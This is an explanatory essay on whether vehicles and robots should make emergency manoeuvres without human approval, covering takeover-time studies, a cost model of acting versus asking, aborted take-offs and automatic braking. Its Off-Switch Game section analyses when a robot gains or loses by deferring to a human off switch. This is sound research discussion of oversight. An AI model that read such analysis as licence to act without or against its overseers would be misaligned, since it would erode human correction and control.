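# Whether Robots and Vehicles Should Make Emergency Manoeuvres Without Human Authorisation

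## The question, and how long a human answer takes

An emergency manoeuvre is a sudden change of motion meant to prevent a collision or make it less severe. For example, a car brakes hard, an aircraft climbs, or a warehouse robot stops abruptly. Many machines now have the sensors and controls to start such a manoeuvre alone, and their designers and regulators must decide whether to allow this. A machine *acts first* if it carries out the manoeuvre without a person's approval and reports it afterwards, if at all. An *authorisation requirement* means that the machine may not start the manoeuvre until a person approves it.

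Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 30 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). At a deceleration of 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, the car needs v²/2a = 13.9²/16, or about 12 m, to stop. If it brakes at once (ignoring the fraction of a second that the sensors and brakes need), it stops 18 m short of the pedestrian. If it must first wait for a person to authorise braking, and the person takes 2.7 seconds, roughly the average in the research described below, the car travels about 37 m before braking begins and needs about 50 m in all. It reaches the pedestrian at full speed after 2.16 seconds, before the person has answered.

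Full braking can save her only if it starts within 1.3 seconds of her stepping out, by which point the car is 12 m away. Those 1.3 seconds are the *time budget*, the interval from detecting a hazard to the last moment when a manoeuvre can still avert the harm. Studies of driving often count up to the collision instead, which here gives 2.16 seconds. The difference is v/2a, so it grows with speed, from 0.9 seconds at 50 km/h to 2.1 seconds at 120 km/h. Braking that starts after the budget has run out can still reduce the speed of impact. If it starts after 1.5 seconds, the car hits her at about 24 km/h.

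### What the machine may do before anyone answers

Acting and asking are two points on a longer line. In order of how much the machine may do alone:

1. The machine only warns. The car sounds an alarm, and the driver brakes or doesn't.
2. The machine asks. It has selected a manoeuvre and holds it back until a person approves.
3. The machine acts unless someone objects. A person has a set time, the *veto window*, in which to stop a manoeuvre that will otherwise go ahead.
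4. The machine acts first, but a person can cancel or overpower the manoeuvre once it has begun. This power is an *override*.
5. The machine acts first and ignores the person's controls until it has finished.

If the driver does nothing, a car that only warns or asks will not brake, while a car that offers a veto or acts first will brake to a full stop.

The idea of ranking machines by how much they do without a person goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Its scale has ten levels, from a person doing everything to the computer deciding and acting without regard to the person. At level five, the computer carries out its choice if the person approves. At level six, it acts unless the person stops it, and at level seven, it acts and then reports.

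The levels above seven mostly concern how much the computer tells the person afterwards. In a car emergency, whether the driver can override the brakes or steering matters more. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, calls a system that permits an override "soft protection" and one that does not "hard protection". He notes that drivers sometimes prefer soft protection, even though it may prevent fewer of their mistakes.

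These distinctions shrink as time runs short. A veto window that closes before a person can respond is equivalent to acting first and announcing it, and in the pedestrian example no window could last longer than 1.3 seconds. Inagaki has a similar doubt about overriding automatic emergency braking, because the driver would have to watch the braking, judge it wrong, decide to intervene and do so within a few seconds.

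### The parts of a human answer

If the person is in a remote control room, the picture of the scene has to travel there and the answer has to travel back. At 50 km/h, a vehicle moves 1.4 m during every tenth of a second of this signal delay. The person also has to notice the signal, look at the scene and understand it, decide what to do, and respond with a hand or foot.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes much the same sequence for drivers who take back control from an automated car. It cites an experiment in which moving the arms from another task to the wheel took longer than perceiving and processing the request. Someone who only has to press an "approve" button avoids most of that movement, so takeover times probably overstate how long approval alone takes.

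Driver takeover times overstate the time needed for a considered approval much less than the time needed for an unconsidered one. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, report that the time drivers need to get their hands and feet ready hardly changes between takeover scenarios, which suggests that confusing scenes take longer because drivers need more time to understand them. They therefore measure up to the driver's first conscious input, usually a steering movement of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal more than 10% down, rather than the first touch of the wheel. A person can approve a manoeuvre more quickly, before understanding the situation, but that approval adds no check on the machine.

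### Measured times

The 2019 analysis by Zhang and colleagues is the largest collection of such measurements. It covers 129 studies with 4,556 participants, which yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition. Those averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

Much of the spread comes from how much time drivers had. In an experiment at the long end, they had a 60-second countdown; in one near the short end, they had to brake when a bright red stop sign appeared. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seats before they take over, so 2.72 seconds is not a biological limit. The table gives averages from Zhang and colleagues and the distance a car travels in that time at 50 km/h.

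| Situation | Average takeover time | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 2.72 s | 38 m |
| High urgency (collision within about 8 s, or an instruction to react as fast as possible) | 2.25 s | 31 m |
| Medium urgency | 3.03 s | 42 m |
| Low urgency | 3.95 s | 55 m |
| Driver holding a phone or other device | 3.61 s | 50 m |
| No device in the hands | 2.54 s | 35 m |

The high-urgency figure is the fair one to use for the pedestrian, and it is still slightly longer than the 2.16 seconds the car takes to reach her. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they had to take over. In the few studies that compared types of signal directly, drivers responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to a sound or a vibration than to a purely visual request. Age made no consistent difference.

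Nearly all of these drivers were in simulators, where they faced no real danger, and this may have slowed them down. The 2025 review by Liang and colleagues, which covers 100 articles, also includes 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and the reviewers calculate an overall mean of 1.14 seconds. Drivers in a manufacturer's trials presumably expect the car to ask them to take over, and expectation alone shortened times by about half a second in the 2019 analysis. A driver who brakes after 1.14 seconds stops about 2 m short of the pedestrian. Waiting for a person can therefore work even here if the person is alert and ready, but nobody would want to design for so small a margin.

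### Why the average misleads

Most response times cluster at the fast end, but some are much longer. Liang and colleagues warn that a time budget based on the mean will be too short for the slower people. In one experiment in their review, half the drivers responded within 3.5 seconds, while the slowest took 6.7 seconds.

A rough calculation shows how far the tail can reach. In another of the studies they list, young drivers who had been reading took over after 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. Suppose the individual times follow a log-normal curve, a common shape for response times. Then half the drivers answer within about 3.2 seconds, but one in twenty needs more than 7, and one in a hundred needs more than 9.6. Seven seconds happens to be a budget that experimenters often use. It would look comfortable next to the average, and it would leave about 5%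 of these drivers without enough time. (The situation in that study was not urgent, so the same drivers might have hurried in a real emergency.)

Published averages also leave out some of the worst cases. Zhang and colleagues note that their mean excludes cases where a participant did not react at all. They think collisions depend on extreme values, such as when a driver has fallen asleep, and say their analysis cannot show what time budget is safe. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020), a set of lecture slides by two of the same researchers, says that collisions are the outliers in the distribution.

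Several experiments found that drivers under time pressure responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering harshly.

The machine can sometimes send its request earlier. The studies that Liang and colleagues compare recommend from 5 to 15 seconds' notice, and longer-range sensors can provide more notice. But a driver may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it, and no sensor gives 5 seconds' notice of someone who steps out from behind a parked van.

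### What happens in the meantime

A machine's *waiting state* is what it does until a human answers. A warehouse truck can stand still, a drone can hover, and an aircraft can hold its course. The car travelling at 50 km/h has no similarly safe option, because it can only carry on or slow down.

What the car does while it waits for an answer matters a good deal. Suppose it brakes gently, at 2 m/s², from the moment it detects the pedestrian, and brakes fully when the person authorising it answers after 2.25 seconds. It hits her at about 19 km/h. If it held its speed while waiting for the same answer, it would hit her at 50 km/h. Gentle braking is itself a small manoeuvre without permission, but whether a moving vehicle brakes or holds its speed while waiting, someone decided beforehand that it would do so.

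So far we have assumed that the hazard is real and that the machine recognises it. But the machine can make two kinds of error. A *false activation* is an emergency manoeuvre made when there is no hazard, such as a car braking hard for a harmless shadow. A *missed activation* is a failure to respond to a real hazard.

*Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) models a case in which a car ahead brakes sharply and the driver has not reacted. The machine correctly recognises both facts with probability p, and the driver responds to a warning with probability r. A warning therefore prevents the accident with probability p × r, while automatic braking prevents it with probability p. Since r cannot exceed 1, automatic braking is never worse than a warning when the hazard is real, and it is better whenever drivers sometimes fail to heed the warning.

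When there is no hazard, warning the driver is safer than braking automatically. Both designs produce false alarms equally often, but a needless warning annoys the driver and erodes trust, while needless braking can cause a rear-end collision. The same reasoning applies to a machine that needs a person's approval before it acts. The person will block some false activations but will also respond late to some real hazards, and which matters more depends on how much harm each error does.

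A machine can reduce false activations by watching for longer before deciding. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that this works better for a system that acts than for one that warns, because a late warning leaves the driver less time. With 1.3 seconds available, a car that acts without asking can use most of that time to check whether the pedestrian is really there, but one that needs authorisation must ask almost immediately, when it has the least evidence. Requiring authorisation can therefore cause more false alarms as well as delay.

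### The two positions

People who want machines to act without authorisation begin with human limits. Drivers do not always heed warnings, and they need time to interpret the ones they do heed. Even a driver who understands the situation perfectly may respond too late. Inagaki and Sheridan ask whether a machine that detects this should do nothing just because it has no instruction. A comment published by the Future of Life Institute extends the point to trading algorithms and military drones, which operate in situations that unfold too fast for anyone to follow. Its author would like people to intervene only when the machine's decision differs from what they would have wanted, but concedes that nobody yet knows how to identify those cases.

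The simplest argument for requiring human authorisation is that machines misread situations. Someone looking at the same scene may know that the figure at the kerb is a cardboard advertisement, or that a lorry is close behind. The second argument is that the human bears the ultimate responsibility for safety and so must be in command, a long-standing principle of automation design. Inagaki finds the same assumption in the international Convention on Road Traffic, which expects drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. A machine cannot fully take over that role, because nobody can call it to account. An article on AIhub argues that it is a category mistake to call present AI systems morally autonomous.

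An obvious reply is that the people who designed and approved the machine can answer for what it does. This reply works best for harms they foresaw. Porter (2021) considers the harder cases in a doctoral thesis in philosophy, *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, which examines who, if anyone, is responsible when no one foresaw the harm.

Regulators have also worried that drivers will stop paying attention if the car always rescues them. Because of this concern, Japan limited early automatic braking to reducing the damage of a collision rather than preventing it. Inagaki accepts that drivers may rely too much on systems that drive for long stretches, because those systems save them work, but he doubts that this applies to emergency braking. The system works for only a few seconds, so drivers would gain little by relying on it and would risk their lives.

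Keeping a person in charge has its own problem. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described how automating an industrial process can add to the difficulties with its human operator, who traditionally remains responsible for abnormal conditions. The pedestrian example is an extreme case, because a driver with 1.3 seconds to approve an emergency stop has all of the responsibility but very little control. Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that it is wise to blame such a person merely because the rules gave them authority. This objection to human authorisation is much weaker when the machine can stand still for a minute while someone examines the scene properly.

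## A decision model for acting first or asking

A machine that detects a possible hazard can start a manoeuvre at once, ask a person whether to start it, or carry on as before. Six quantities are enough to compare the options:

- p is the probability that the hazard is real.
- H is the harm if nobody averts it.
- F is the cost of a needless manoeuvre.
- d is the chance that the person approves the manoeuvre when the hazard is real.
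- f is the chance that the person approves it when there is no hazard.
- L is the share of the harm that the delay makes unavoidable. It is 0 if waiting costs nothing and 1 if the answer always comes too late to help.

Assume for now that an immediate manoeuvre always averts the harm. The table gives the average cost of each option.

| Option | Cost if the hazard is real | Cost if there is no hazard | Expected cost |
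|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | F | (1−p)F |
| Ask | H[1−d(1−L)] | fF | pH[1−d(1−L)] + (1−p)fF |
| Do nothing | H | 0 | pH |

If the machine asks and the hazard is real, the person approves the manoeuvre with probability d. The delayed manoeuvre then averts a share 1−L of the harm, so asking averts d(1−L) of the harm on average. If there is no hazard, the person wrongly approves with probability f, and the machine makes a needless manoeuvre.

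### When asking is the cheapest option

Asking beats doing nothing if the harm it averts is worth more than the needless manoeuvres it allows, which means pH·d(1−L) > (1−p)fF. It beats acting if the needless manoeuvres it prevents are worth more than the harm it lets through, which means (1−p)(1−f)F > pH[1−d(1−L)]. Write g for d(1−L) and divide both inequalities by (1−p)H. The odds that the hazard is real, p/(1−p), must then lie between two limits:

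(F/H) × f/g < p/(1−p) < (F/H) × (1−f)/(1−g)

There is a gap between these limits only if f(1−g) < g(1−f), which simplifies to f < g. So asking can be the best option for some p only if d(1−L) exceeds f. This means that the share of real hazards the person averts, after allowing for the delay, must be larger than the share of false alarms they approve.

Asking someone who approves everything (d = f = 1) amounts to acting late, so it fails this test as soon as there is any delay. If the person approves nothing, d = f = 0 and asking amounts to doing nothing. Asking can also fail the test when the person sees only the camera image that misled the machine, because they may well make the same mistake, and f rises towards d however carefully they look.

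As an invented example, let H = 1,000, F = 10, d = 0.95 and f = 0.05. An accident is then 100 times as bad as a needless emergency stop, and the person is right 19 times out of 20 in both situations. If there is no one to ask, the machine should act when p is above about 1%, because the threshold odds, F/H, are 1 to 100. The next table shows how delay changes the range in which asking is best.

| L (share of the harm lost to delay) | Asking is best if p is between |
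|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% and 16% |
| 0.1 | 0.06% and 6.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.07% and 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.11% and 1.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.52% and 1.04% |
| 1 | never |

The upper limit falls quickly at first. With no delay, asking lets through 5% of the harm from real hazards, all of it from wrong refusals. If delay makes a tenth of the harm unavoidable, asking lets through 14.5%, almost three times as much. The range closes at L = 0.95, where d(1−L) has fallen to f.

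The range shrinks towards p = 1%, where acting and doing nothing have about the same average loss (9.9 and 10) and a person's opinion is most valuable. Asking without delay would reduce the average loss there to about 1.

The probability p can be much lower than the accuracy of the sensors, with which it is easily confused. Suppose one scene in a thousand contains a real hazard, and the detector catches 99% of hazards but also raises an alarm in 1% of harmless scenes. Only about 9% of alarms are then real, because harmless scenes are so much more common. With the losses above, the expected loss is 9.1 from acting on such an alarm and 5 from asking, if the answer takes no useful time, so the machine should ask. If the delay makes a fifth of the harm unavoidable, the expected loss from asking rises to 22, and the machine should act even though most of its alarms are false.

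### Slow answers and silence

Response times vary, so L has to be an average over fast and slow answers. If the delay causes no loss for 19 answers in 20 and the twentieth comes too late to help at all, L is 0.05, and the upper limit for asking falls from 16% to about 9%.

L also depends on what the machine does while it waits for an answer. In the pedestrian example, L is 1 if the car holds its speed while it waits, so asking is pointless. Braking gently while waiting cuts the impact speed from 50 to about 19 km/h. If harm grows with the square of the impact speed (a rough assumption), L drops to about 0.14, and asking becomes the best option for p between roughly 0.06% and 5%. Designers can therefore make human approval more useful without needing people to respond faster. This calculation ignores the downside of braking gently when the road is clear.

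Sometimes the person doesn't answer, which stops the machine under an authorisation requirement but not under a veto window. If silence is equally common for real and false alarms, it carries no information, and the machine faces the same choice between acting and doing nothing, but later. It should act if p(1−L)H is greater than (1−p)F. With the invented values of H and F and no delay, a veto window is better than an authorisation requirement when p is above 1%, and worse below that.

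Simulations of a nuclear plant give some support to veto windows. In *Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki (2003) describes how he and two colleagues modelled the emergency procedure for a ruptured steam-generator tube, in which operators must shut off the coolant flow through a pipe. They compared automation that needs approval, automation that allows a veto, and automation that acts and then reports. The veto design finished the task sequence fastest on average, while automation that acted first put the least mental load on the operator. Both results are for simulated operators.

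If there is no time for a veto, the machine can still tell the person what it is about to do and then do it immediately. *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) adds this to Sheridan and Verplank's scale as level 6.5, between a veto window and reporting afterwards. In the cost model this is identical to acting first, but the announcement is meant to keep people from being startled by the machine's behaviour and wondering what it will do next.

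### Who should abort a take-off

The idea of settling such questions by expected cost is much older than today's robots. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) offers a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine is better at detecting a failure. The criterion depends on the probability that each will miss a failure or raise a false alarm, the costs of wrong decisions and benefits of right ones, and the prior probability of a failure.

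In another example with invented numbers, a person misses 10% of failures and raises a false alarm 0.5% of the time, while the automation misses 1% and raises a false alarm 2% of the time. With H = 1,000 and F = 10, the automation has the lower expected loss once the prior probability of a failure is above about 0.17%. If failures are rarer than that, its extra false alarms outweigh the benefit of the extra failures it catches. This comparison assumes that either the person or the automation does the whole job, whereas in the three-option model the machine detects the hazard and the person checks it.

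In Inagaki's analysis of aborted take-offs, the choice between acting first and asking depends on time. Suppose an engine fails while an airliner is accelerating along the runway. The pilots must either stop or continue into the air and make an emergency landing. The standard rule is to stop below a speed called V1 and continue at or above it. V1 varies with factors such as the aircraft's weight and the length of the runway. The rule is simple, but according to Inagaki the pilots have only 1 or 2 seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide, and begin to throttle back the engines.

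His model allows for false alerts from the engine sensor. It also allows for mistaken pilots, since a blown tyre or a bird strike can feel much like an engine failure, and for pilots who cannot decide whether the alert is true. Wrong and late decisions have costs that depend on the situation. By comparing the expected losses once an alert has sounded, he concludes that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide:

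- When the aircraft is far below V1, the pilot should have authority.
- When it is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate over whether the engine has really failed, the computer should have authority.
- In between, the answer depends on the circumstances.

The three-option model predicts this pattern, with the time budget shrinking as the aircraft speeds up. But take-off also shows that the model underestimates the harm a late answer can do, because it assumes that a delayed manoeuvre is at worst useless. An aircraft that starts to brake after V1 may run off the end of the runway when it could have continued safely. This corresponds to an L greater than 1 in the formula, in which case asking is never the best option.

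An "Engine failure" message on the display means "stop" before V1 and "continue" after it, and pilots sometimes misinterpret it. Inagaki shows that if the pilot is always to have authority, the display should show "Go" or "Abort" instead. In experiments he ran with two colleagues, however, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority could pass between the pilot and the computer.

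Designers sometimes decide that a system should delay even telling the pilot about a problem. If an engine catches fire during take-off, the fire bell may stay silent after V1 until the aircraft has climbed to, say, 400 feet or 25 seconds have passed. The sensors have detected the fire, but the pilots could do little about it before then, and an alarm might tempt them to abandon the take-off.

### Taking control of a lane change

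Inagaki and Sheridan later applied the same reasoning to a machine that takes authority from a driver on its own initiative. Besides the braking case, they consider a driver who is about to change lanes without noticing a faster car approaching from behind. The computer infers the driver's intention, for instance from repeated glances at the side mirror, and checks the neighbouring lane. It can then warn the driver, stiffen the steering wheel, or ignore the steering input for a while.

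To prevent the accident, the computer must recognise both the driver's intention and the danger. Suppose it recognises each 90% of the time, independently. If it then ignores the driver's steering, it prevents 81% of these accidents. If it only warns, and 70% of drivers heed the warning, it prevents 57%. These percentages are invented, but the paper multiplies probabilities in the same way. Stiffening the wheel prevents a share between these two if drivers give way to it more often than they heed a warning.

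The ranking can change when the computer is wrong. A driver can push through a stiff wheel to make a safe lane change, but not if the computer ignores the steering. Letting the driver override the computer therefore lowers F, the harm from a needless intervention, and justifies acting at a lower p. This matters more for lane changes than for braking, because sensors can detect almost for certain whether the driver is pressing the brake pedal, but the computer can only estimate what the driver intends.

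F should probably also include the driver's annoyance. In driving-simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan cite, the computer never made a mistake, and participants readily accepted automatic braking. They did not fully accept a system that blocked their lane changes, although it prevented more accidents than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing what they want.

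### The off-switch game, with a clock

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a well-known result in AI safety that seems to favour asking every time. It models a robot that is designed to be useful to a human but is uncertain what the human values. The robot can take an action worth U to the human, where U may be negative. It can act at once, which yields U; switch itself off, which yields 0; or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

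A rational human who knows U allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U,0)], where E stands for the average over everything the robot considers possible. Without waiting, the robot can do no better than act if U is positive on average and switch itself off otherwise, which is worth max(E[U],0). The advantage of waiting is the difference:

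E[max(U,0)] − max(E[U],0)

The gain from waiting for the human is never negative, because the human can choose the better outcome in each case, while the robot has to make one choice for all the cases it cannot tell apart. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to a standard theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better.

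An emergency stop fits the same formula. Relative to doing nothing, braking is worth H = 1,000 if the hazard is real and −10 if it isn't. Let p be 5%. Braking at once is then worth 50 − 9.5 = 40.5 on average. Waiting for a perfectly informed human is worth 50, because the human permits the braking only when it is needed. The advantage of 9.5 is just the cost of the needless stops. (In the original game the robot is unsure about the human's preferences, while here it is unsure about the road. The arithmetic is the same as long as the human knows the answer.)

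The original game does not include delay. Suppose that when braking is needed, waiting for a human loses a share L of the benefit. Waiting is then worth 50(1−L), which is less than the 40.5 from acting immediately once L exceeds 0.19. So even a human who never makes a mistake isn't worth waiting for if the delay loses more than about a fifth of the benefit. At p = 50% the limit is 1%, because the robot is so likely to be right that a human has little to correct.

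Human error can reverse the result even when there is no delay. With d = 0.95, f = 0.05 and p still at 50%, waiting is worth about 475, while acting is worth 495. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool without an adult, and write that it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is σ²S − |μ|C. S measures how strongly the human's permission responds to a small increase in U, and C is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if it were overruled equally often but at random, regardless of U. Waiting is better when the robot is very unsure and the human's choices track what is actually good, and worse when the robot is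 nearly certain and the human acts more or less at random.

Their model of human error fits emergencies poorly, though. It assumes people occasionally choose wrongly when little is at stake and almost never when a great deal is. In an emergency the stakes are high, and people err because they have no time to look. The model would therefore make human approval look more reliable than it is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops both the normal curve and this pattern of error as typically unrealistic. It extends the result to any beliefs and any distribution of human irrationality, and finds that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics.

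For designers, the game mostly shows how much depends on the robot judging its own uncertainty accurately. A robot that is too sure of itself has no incentive to wait for correction, while one that is too unsure will keep stopping to ask and get little done. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss of usefulness grows as the robot has more actions to choose from.

### Setting a threshold from data

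A robot can report 90% confidence and be right only half the time. One remedy is to keep the scores as they are and use past cases to learn how high a score must be to be reliable. KnowNo, the method presented in *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), does this for robots that plan with a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. In the paper's example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal.

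KnowNo works as follows:

1. The language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a confidence score between 0 and 1.
2. Beforehand, the researchers collected 400 example situations and labelled the right answer in each. For every example they calculated 1 minus the model's confidence in the right answer, so a high value means that the model was badly surprised.
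3. They chose a target, such as success in 85% of cases, and found the value that about 85% of the examples did not exceed. With 400 examples, this is the 341st value in ascending order. (In practice they made it slightly stricter, to allow for an unlucky set of examples.)
4. Suppose this value is 0.8. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.2. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If there are several, it asks a person to choose.

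The technique is called conformal prediction. Its guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is very inaccurate, provided that new situations come from the same mix as the examples. When Ren and colleagues swapped in a weaker model biased towards the last two options, the system still met the 85% target in planning, but it asked for help 86% of the time instead of 67%.

They tested the method on real robots in two main tasks, sorting toy food by a person's tastes and handling objects in an office kitchen. They compared it with a simpler rule that adds options until their total confidence passes a fixed level, and they tuned this rule to plan as well as the method did.

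| Task and method | Tasks completed | How often the robot asked |
|---|---|---|
| Toy food, KnowNo | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Toy food, simpler rule | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Toy food, never asking | 38% | 0 |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, simpler rule | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, never asking | 51% | 0 |

Asking for help roughly doubled the success rate with the toy food. Calibration removed some unnecessary questions, but KnowNo still needed help at least once in 92% of the toy-food trials. Although 87% of the kitchen robot's plans were right, it fell short of its 85% target because it sometimes failed to carry out a good plan. The guarantee covers only the choice of plan, and it assumes that people always answer correctly.

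None of this was an emergency, and the robot could wait in front of the microwave for as long as the person liked, so L was 0. The threshold also comes from a target success rate and ignores how bad each mistake is, so choosing the wrong snack counts the same as putting metal in the microwave. For an emergency manoeuvre, designers would need to group past alarms by the machine's confidence, count how many in each group were real, and apply the two limits from the cost model. With the invented costs, if 3% of the alarms in a group were real, the machine should ask when L is 0.2 and act when L is 0.5.

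They would also need far more than 400 examples. If 400 alarms of some type have all been false, the rate of real hazards among alarms of that type could still be as high as 0.75% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). To be equally sure that the rate is below 0.05%, where doing nothing becomes the best option, they would need about 5,700 alarms with no real hazards.

### Where the model is weak

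An error in p doesn't matter very much if getting an answer takes no useful time. Asking is then best for any p from 0.05% to 16%, a factor of about 300, so an estimate can be off by a factor of ten and still lead to the right choice. At L = 0.9 the top of the range is only twice the bottom, and the machine would need a very good estimate of p to identify when asking is best. The gain would hardly justify the effort, since at p = 1% asking would reduce the expected loss by less than 0.4 compared with acting. The dangerous mistake is to underestimate p so badly that the machine does nothing. If the true p is 9%, ignoring the alarm gives an expected loss of 90, about ten times the expected loss from acting.

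The limits depend only on the ratio F/H, so nobody has to value an injury and a needless stop separately. If a needless stop were ten times as bad as assumed, perhaps because of heavy traffic close behind, the machine should act without asking only above 66% instead of 16%. The condition d(1−L) > f does not depend on F or H, so people can agree that an answer that always comes too late is useless, however much they disagree about how bad an accident is.

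A single ratio also doesn't show that H falls on the pedestrian and F on the driver behind, who had no say. And minimising an average may be wrong when one of the outcomes is a death. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value. One candidate is to make the worst possible outcome as mild as possible. With the invented numbers, that would mean always acting, because the worst outcome would then be a needless stop. This rule gives no guidance if a needless stop could kill someone too.

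The model treats d and f as fixed, although people change with experience. A reviewer who gets too many requests may start approving them without looking. People can also come to rely on being asked. In an experiment that Inagaki reported in 2005, twenty students used a simulated cruise control that could slow the car only gently. For three trials they had to notice for themselves when the car ahead braked hard, and for the next seven an alert told them to take over. In the eleventh trial the alert failed to sound, and they responded significantly later than before. The three-option model leaves out this drawback because it starts when the machine has already detected something.

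Responsibility doesn't appear in the model either. Two designs with the same expected cost count as equally good, even if a person made the decision in one and nobody did in the other. Philosophers disagree about how to fill this gap. *Distributed responsibility in human–machine interactions* (Strasser, 2021) discusses how people and artificial agents might share responsibility. Adding a number for responsibility would not settle that question, but the model can show how much following a principle adds to the expected cost. For the alarm with p = 9% and L = 0.2, asking has an expected cost of 22 and acting has one of 9. Requiring human approval therefore adds 13 per alarm, somewhat more than the cost of a needless emergency stop.

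## Automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is the most familiar example of a machine that acts without waiting for human authorisation. A car with AEB warns the driver of an approaching collision, then brakes by itself if the driver does nothing, or adds force if the driver brakes too weakly. In 2016, twenty carmakers promised to fit it to nearly all the cars and light trucks they sold in the United States. They met the pledge's last target in 2026, according to ClubAlfa's *Stellantis crosses the finish line as heavy-duty trucks finally get standard AEB*.

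### From detection to full braking

Designs differ, but a typical system works like this:

1. A radar measures the distance and closing speed of objects ahead, and a camera classifies them as vehicles, pedestrians or something else. Some cars use only cameras.
2. Software links detections from one moment to the next into tracks, so that a reflection that appears once and vanishes does not count as an object. It also predicts the car's path, to separate an obstacle in the lane from a parked car beside it.
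3. For each object in the path, the software divides the distance by the closing speed to get the *time to collision*. If a car is travelling at 72 km/h (20 m/s) and a stopped car is 60 m ahead, the time to collision is 3 seconds. If the vehicle ahead is braking, the calculation has to allow for a closing speed that is still rising.
4. At a first limit, often between 2 and 3 seconds, the car sounds an alarm and shows a warning light. It may also move the brake pads closer to the discs so that the brakes will respond faster.
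5. If the driver still does nothing, many systems brake partially. This takes off some speed and is harder to ignore than a sound.
6. At a later limit, the system brakes as hard as the tyres allow.

In most cars, the driver can cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator firmly, and in many by steering sharply. This is the "soft protection" that Inagaki describes. It lets a driver trapped on a railway crossing escape by driving through the barrier. It is less effective against false activations because, as Inagaki points out, the driver has little time to respond.

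### Why the car waits so long

A driver who approaches a stopped car quickly may be about to brake or change lanes. If AEB intervenes too early, it brakes when the driver didn't need help. Designers therefore try to make the system wait until the driver can hardly avoid the crash.

A driver closing on an obstacle at speed v can avoid it by braking fully no later than v/(2a) seconds before the collision, where a is the deceleration. The last moment for swerving hardly depends on speed. Moving 2 m sideways at an acceleration of 5 m/s² takes √(2×2/5), or about 0.9 seconds. The table compares the two times for a stopped car ahead, assuming braking at 8 m/s² and no lag in the brakes.

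| Speed | Last moment to brake | Last moment to swerve | Impact speed if braking starts at the last moment to swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.5 s | 0.9 s | no impact |
| 50 km/h | 0.9 s | 0.9 s | no impact |
| 80 km/h | 1.4 s | 0.9 s | 48 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 1.7 s | 0.9 s | 70 km/h |
| 145 km/h | 2.5 s | 0.9 s | 116 km/h |

Up to about 50 km/h, the car can wait until the driver can no longer avoid a collision and still stop in time. At higher speeds, it must either brake while the driver could still swerve or brake too late to prevent the collision. At 100 km/h, braking prevents the collision only if it starts about 0.8 seconds before the driver's last chance to swerve.

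An invented example shows how close the choice between early and late braking can be. Suppose 10,000 drivers approach a stopped car at 100 km/h. At 1.7 seconds before impact, 9,500 have already braked or steered away, 490 are about to, and 10 have not seen the car. If AEB brakes then, it prevents all 10 crashes but brakes needlessly 490 times. If it waits until 0.9 seconds before impact, it brakes needlessly only twice, but the 10 crashes still happen, at 70 km/h instead of 100.

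If a crash counts as 1,000 units of harm and a needless stop as 10, as in the previous section, and the harm from a crash grows with the square of the impact speed, braking early causes 4,900 units of harm in total and braking late about 4,870. The difference is small enough that a few more inattentive drivers would make early braking better, while slightly more dangerous needless stops would strengthen the case for waiting. A needless beep does far less harm than a needless stop, so the car can warn the driver well before it brakes.

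### How many crashes it prevents

The largest study of AEB in real traffic comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) pool their data. In 2025, PARTS published results for about 98 million vehicles of model years 2015 to 2023, using carmakers' records of each vehicle's equipment and police reports of crashes. Relative to crashes that AEB should not affect, vehicles with AEB ran into the back of another vehicle 49% less often than vehicles without it. The reduction was 46% for the oldest model years in the study and 52% for the newest.

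The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, had found almost the same effect earlier. Its researcher Jessica Cicchino reported in 2017 that cars with both a collision warning and AEB ran into the vehicle ahead 50% less often than the same models without them. A warning alone reduced these crashes by 27%.

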